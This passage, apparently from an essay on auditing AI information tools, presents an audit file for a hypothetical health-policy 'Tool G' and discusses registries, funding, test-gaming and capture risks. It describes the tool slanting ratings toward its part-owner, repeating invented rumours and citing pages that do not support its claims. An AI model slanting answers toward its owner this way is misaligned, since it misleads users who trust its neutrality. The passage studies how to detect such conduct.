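| Accuracy audit | Wrong on 16 of 400 questions about rules and entitlements (4%) | Outdated or invented rules | Repeat |
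| Adversarial test | Repeated 6 of 60 newly invented rumours | Weakness on subjects with few sources | Repeat with new rumours |
| Flip test | Rates proposals 0.9 points higher out of 10 under its part-owner's name than under a rival insurer's | Slant towards the owner | Repeat |
| Citation check | The cited page supports the claim 71% of the time | Links that only look like support | Repeat |
| Cross-party panel | 58% of answers win a majority on both sides | One-sided answers | Repeat on a sample |
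| Forecast record | Brier score of 0.17 over 250 forecasts, against 0.16 for the long-run average | Overconfidence | Start again |
| Complaints | 37 upheld, with a typical correction time of nine days | A company that ignores its mistakes | Keep, marked with the old version |

The accuracy audit offers some reassurance to someone asking about free prescriptions. It is little help to someone asking whether insurers should run hospitals, because that question has no agreed answer to check against. The ownership entry and the flip test are more useful there, especially together. Many owners never interfere, and a flip test can show a shift for other reasons, but a shift that favours the owner is stronger evidence of interference than either finding alone. Tool G's forecasts have a skill of 1 − 0.17/0.16 = −6%, so a user who wants to know next year's waiting times would do slightly better with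 the long-run average.

A single overall grade would hide all this, because the good accuracy result would make up for the slant.

Suppose the company then replaces version 4.2 with 4.3. The registry keeps the old results on display but marks them as out of date. The auditor, who has kept the 400 questions secret, tests the new version on them. It corrects nine of the 16 old mistakes but makes 25 new ones, which doubles the error rate to 8%. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 9 would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred.

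Repeating the audit might take a few weeks, but building a new forecast record takes months. The company could start that record early by running version 4.3 alongside 4.2 before the switch, much as ECMWF put experimental weather models on its charts while their records accumulated.

A better file would give the estimated chance of an error on the exact question a user has just asked. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which AIMS runs from Stanford, tests whether software can make such estimates. Entrants write code that predicts whether a particular AI system answered a particular question correctly, and the organisers grade the predictions with the Brier score. Entries closed on 30 November 2026, and the final analysis was due to start the next day.

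Most users would never open the file, but hospitals choosing a tool and journalists comparing several might. An app store could also refuse any health tool without an up-to-date file, similar to an arrangement Evans and colleagues suggested.

### One authority or several?

A single registry would be easier for the public to recognise, and companies could not pick the most lenient of several. But anyone who captured it would control every rating. Evans and colleagues lean towards several registries, at least while people are still learning how to run them, though they note that having more of them gives somebody more chances to capture one.

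If each of five bodies has an independent 10% chance of being captured, there is a 41% chance that at least one is captured, but less than a 1% chance that a majority are. Several bodies are therefore safer than one if people look at what most of them conclude, but more dangerous if each company can advertise whichever verdict it likes best.

Evans and colleagues also discuss a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the standard and licenses competing private firms to enforce it. Another compromise would be a shared registry of test answers, which any group could grade by its own published rules. A biased grader would then be easier to catch, since its rivals would be grading the same answers.

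### Who should pay?

The market alone probably won't pay for enough of this. Evans and colleagues argue that the benefits of truthful AI are spread across society, and that customers can't easily pay to avoid falsehoods because they can't detect all of them.

Philanthropists have started funding this work. Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes a $1 million programme, run with the free-speech group FIRE, whose first round went to 27 recipients. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is using public money to support Scientist AI, a project that includes a system for tracking where web data came from and how trustworthy it is.

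These sums are small compared with the cost of regular testing. If two people each spend 20 minutes grading each of Tool G's 400 answers, at $50 an hour, one accuracy audit costs about $13,000. Auditing ten tools four times a year would cost about $530,000. The whole Cosmos programme would pay for less than two years of these audits, which are only one entry in the file. The real cost could be several times higher, because the EBU's journalists sometimes needed hours to check a single answer.

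AI companies could easily afford this. A compulsory levy, paid into a central fund that assigns the auditors, would avoid the worst conflicts of interest, as it did in Gujarat. But a government would have to impose the levy, and could threaten to cut the fund if it disliked the results. Mixed funding seems safest, because no single payer could close the registry.

### Open methods and gaming

Raters have to show their methods if they want sceptics to believe them, but a company that knows exactly how a test works can prepare for it. AIMS requires the ten best teams to publish their code to appear in the final ranking, so anyone can inspect a winning method. The organisers never release the AI answers they use for scoring, which prevents teams from tuning their entries to those answers in advance.

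A registry could likewise publish its marking rules but keep its current questions secret, while letting rival raters inspect the questions in confidence. Forethought also suggests changing the scoring methods from time to time, though that makes scores harder to compare across years.

### Would it become an arbiter of truth?

Evans and colleagues take seriously the fear that a body like this could become the "Ministry of Truth" from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They describe how this could happen gradually. Politicians appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings become precedents. AI systems that the judges approved then help make later rulings, so the original bias outlasts the people who introduced it.

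Defenders can reply that a registry would score methods and records without taking sides in disputes. For example, it would report that Tool G's answer changed with the insurer's name, but would not rule on whether insurers should run hospitals.

This is a good reply for most of the file, because people who disagree about health policy can still agree on whether a forecast came true or whether a cited page contains a claim. It is weaker for the accuracy audit, because somebody has to write the answer key and decide which questions have a settled answer. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. An auditor who used that as the answer key would have marked down a tool that correctly said it was.

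The registry can limit the damage by dating its answer keys, accepting appeals and rescoring old answers when the evidence changes. For open questions, it could check whether a tool explains why experts disagree, which Marchal and colleagues count as part of competence. Evans and colleagues would also let an AI contradict the adjudicator, as long as it warned users that it was doing so. Grading would still require some judgement, and a registry that everyone relied on could itself become a case of trust lock-in, which is another reason to let rivals grade the same answers.

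### Should the well-meaning build or evaluate?

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought argues that a builder's motives affect a tool through thousands of small design decisions. Ideally, builders would have plenty of money and good incentives, but few organisations have both. Forethought suggests that poorer groups with better incentives concentrate on evaluating tools and publishing the results. This could cost less than building rival tools, and it would give richer companies a reason to improve.

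The charity Full Fact's work shows that a small group can do this usefully. It can ask a leading chatbot the same 22 questions every day, even though it couldn't afford to train one.

The plan has limits. Evaluation becomes more expensive as errors become rarer, and evaluators often depend on companies for access. Scores also only help people choose among existing tools. If every available health-policy tool favours its owner, an evaluator can warn people but can't offer them a better one.

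Forethought notes that it might be bad if the people most worried about trust lock-in left the early market to everyone else, since some tool will get the advantage of being first. For a group with $1 million, evaluating tools is probably better than building one. A group with $1 billion, or a government, could do more by building a tool and letting someone else evaluate it.
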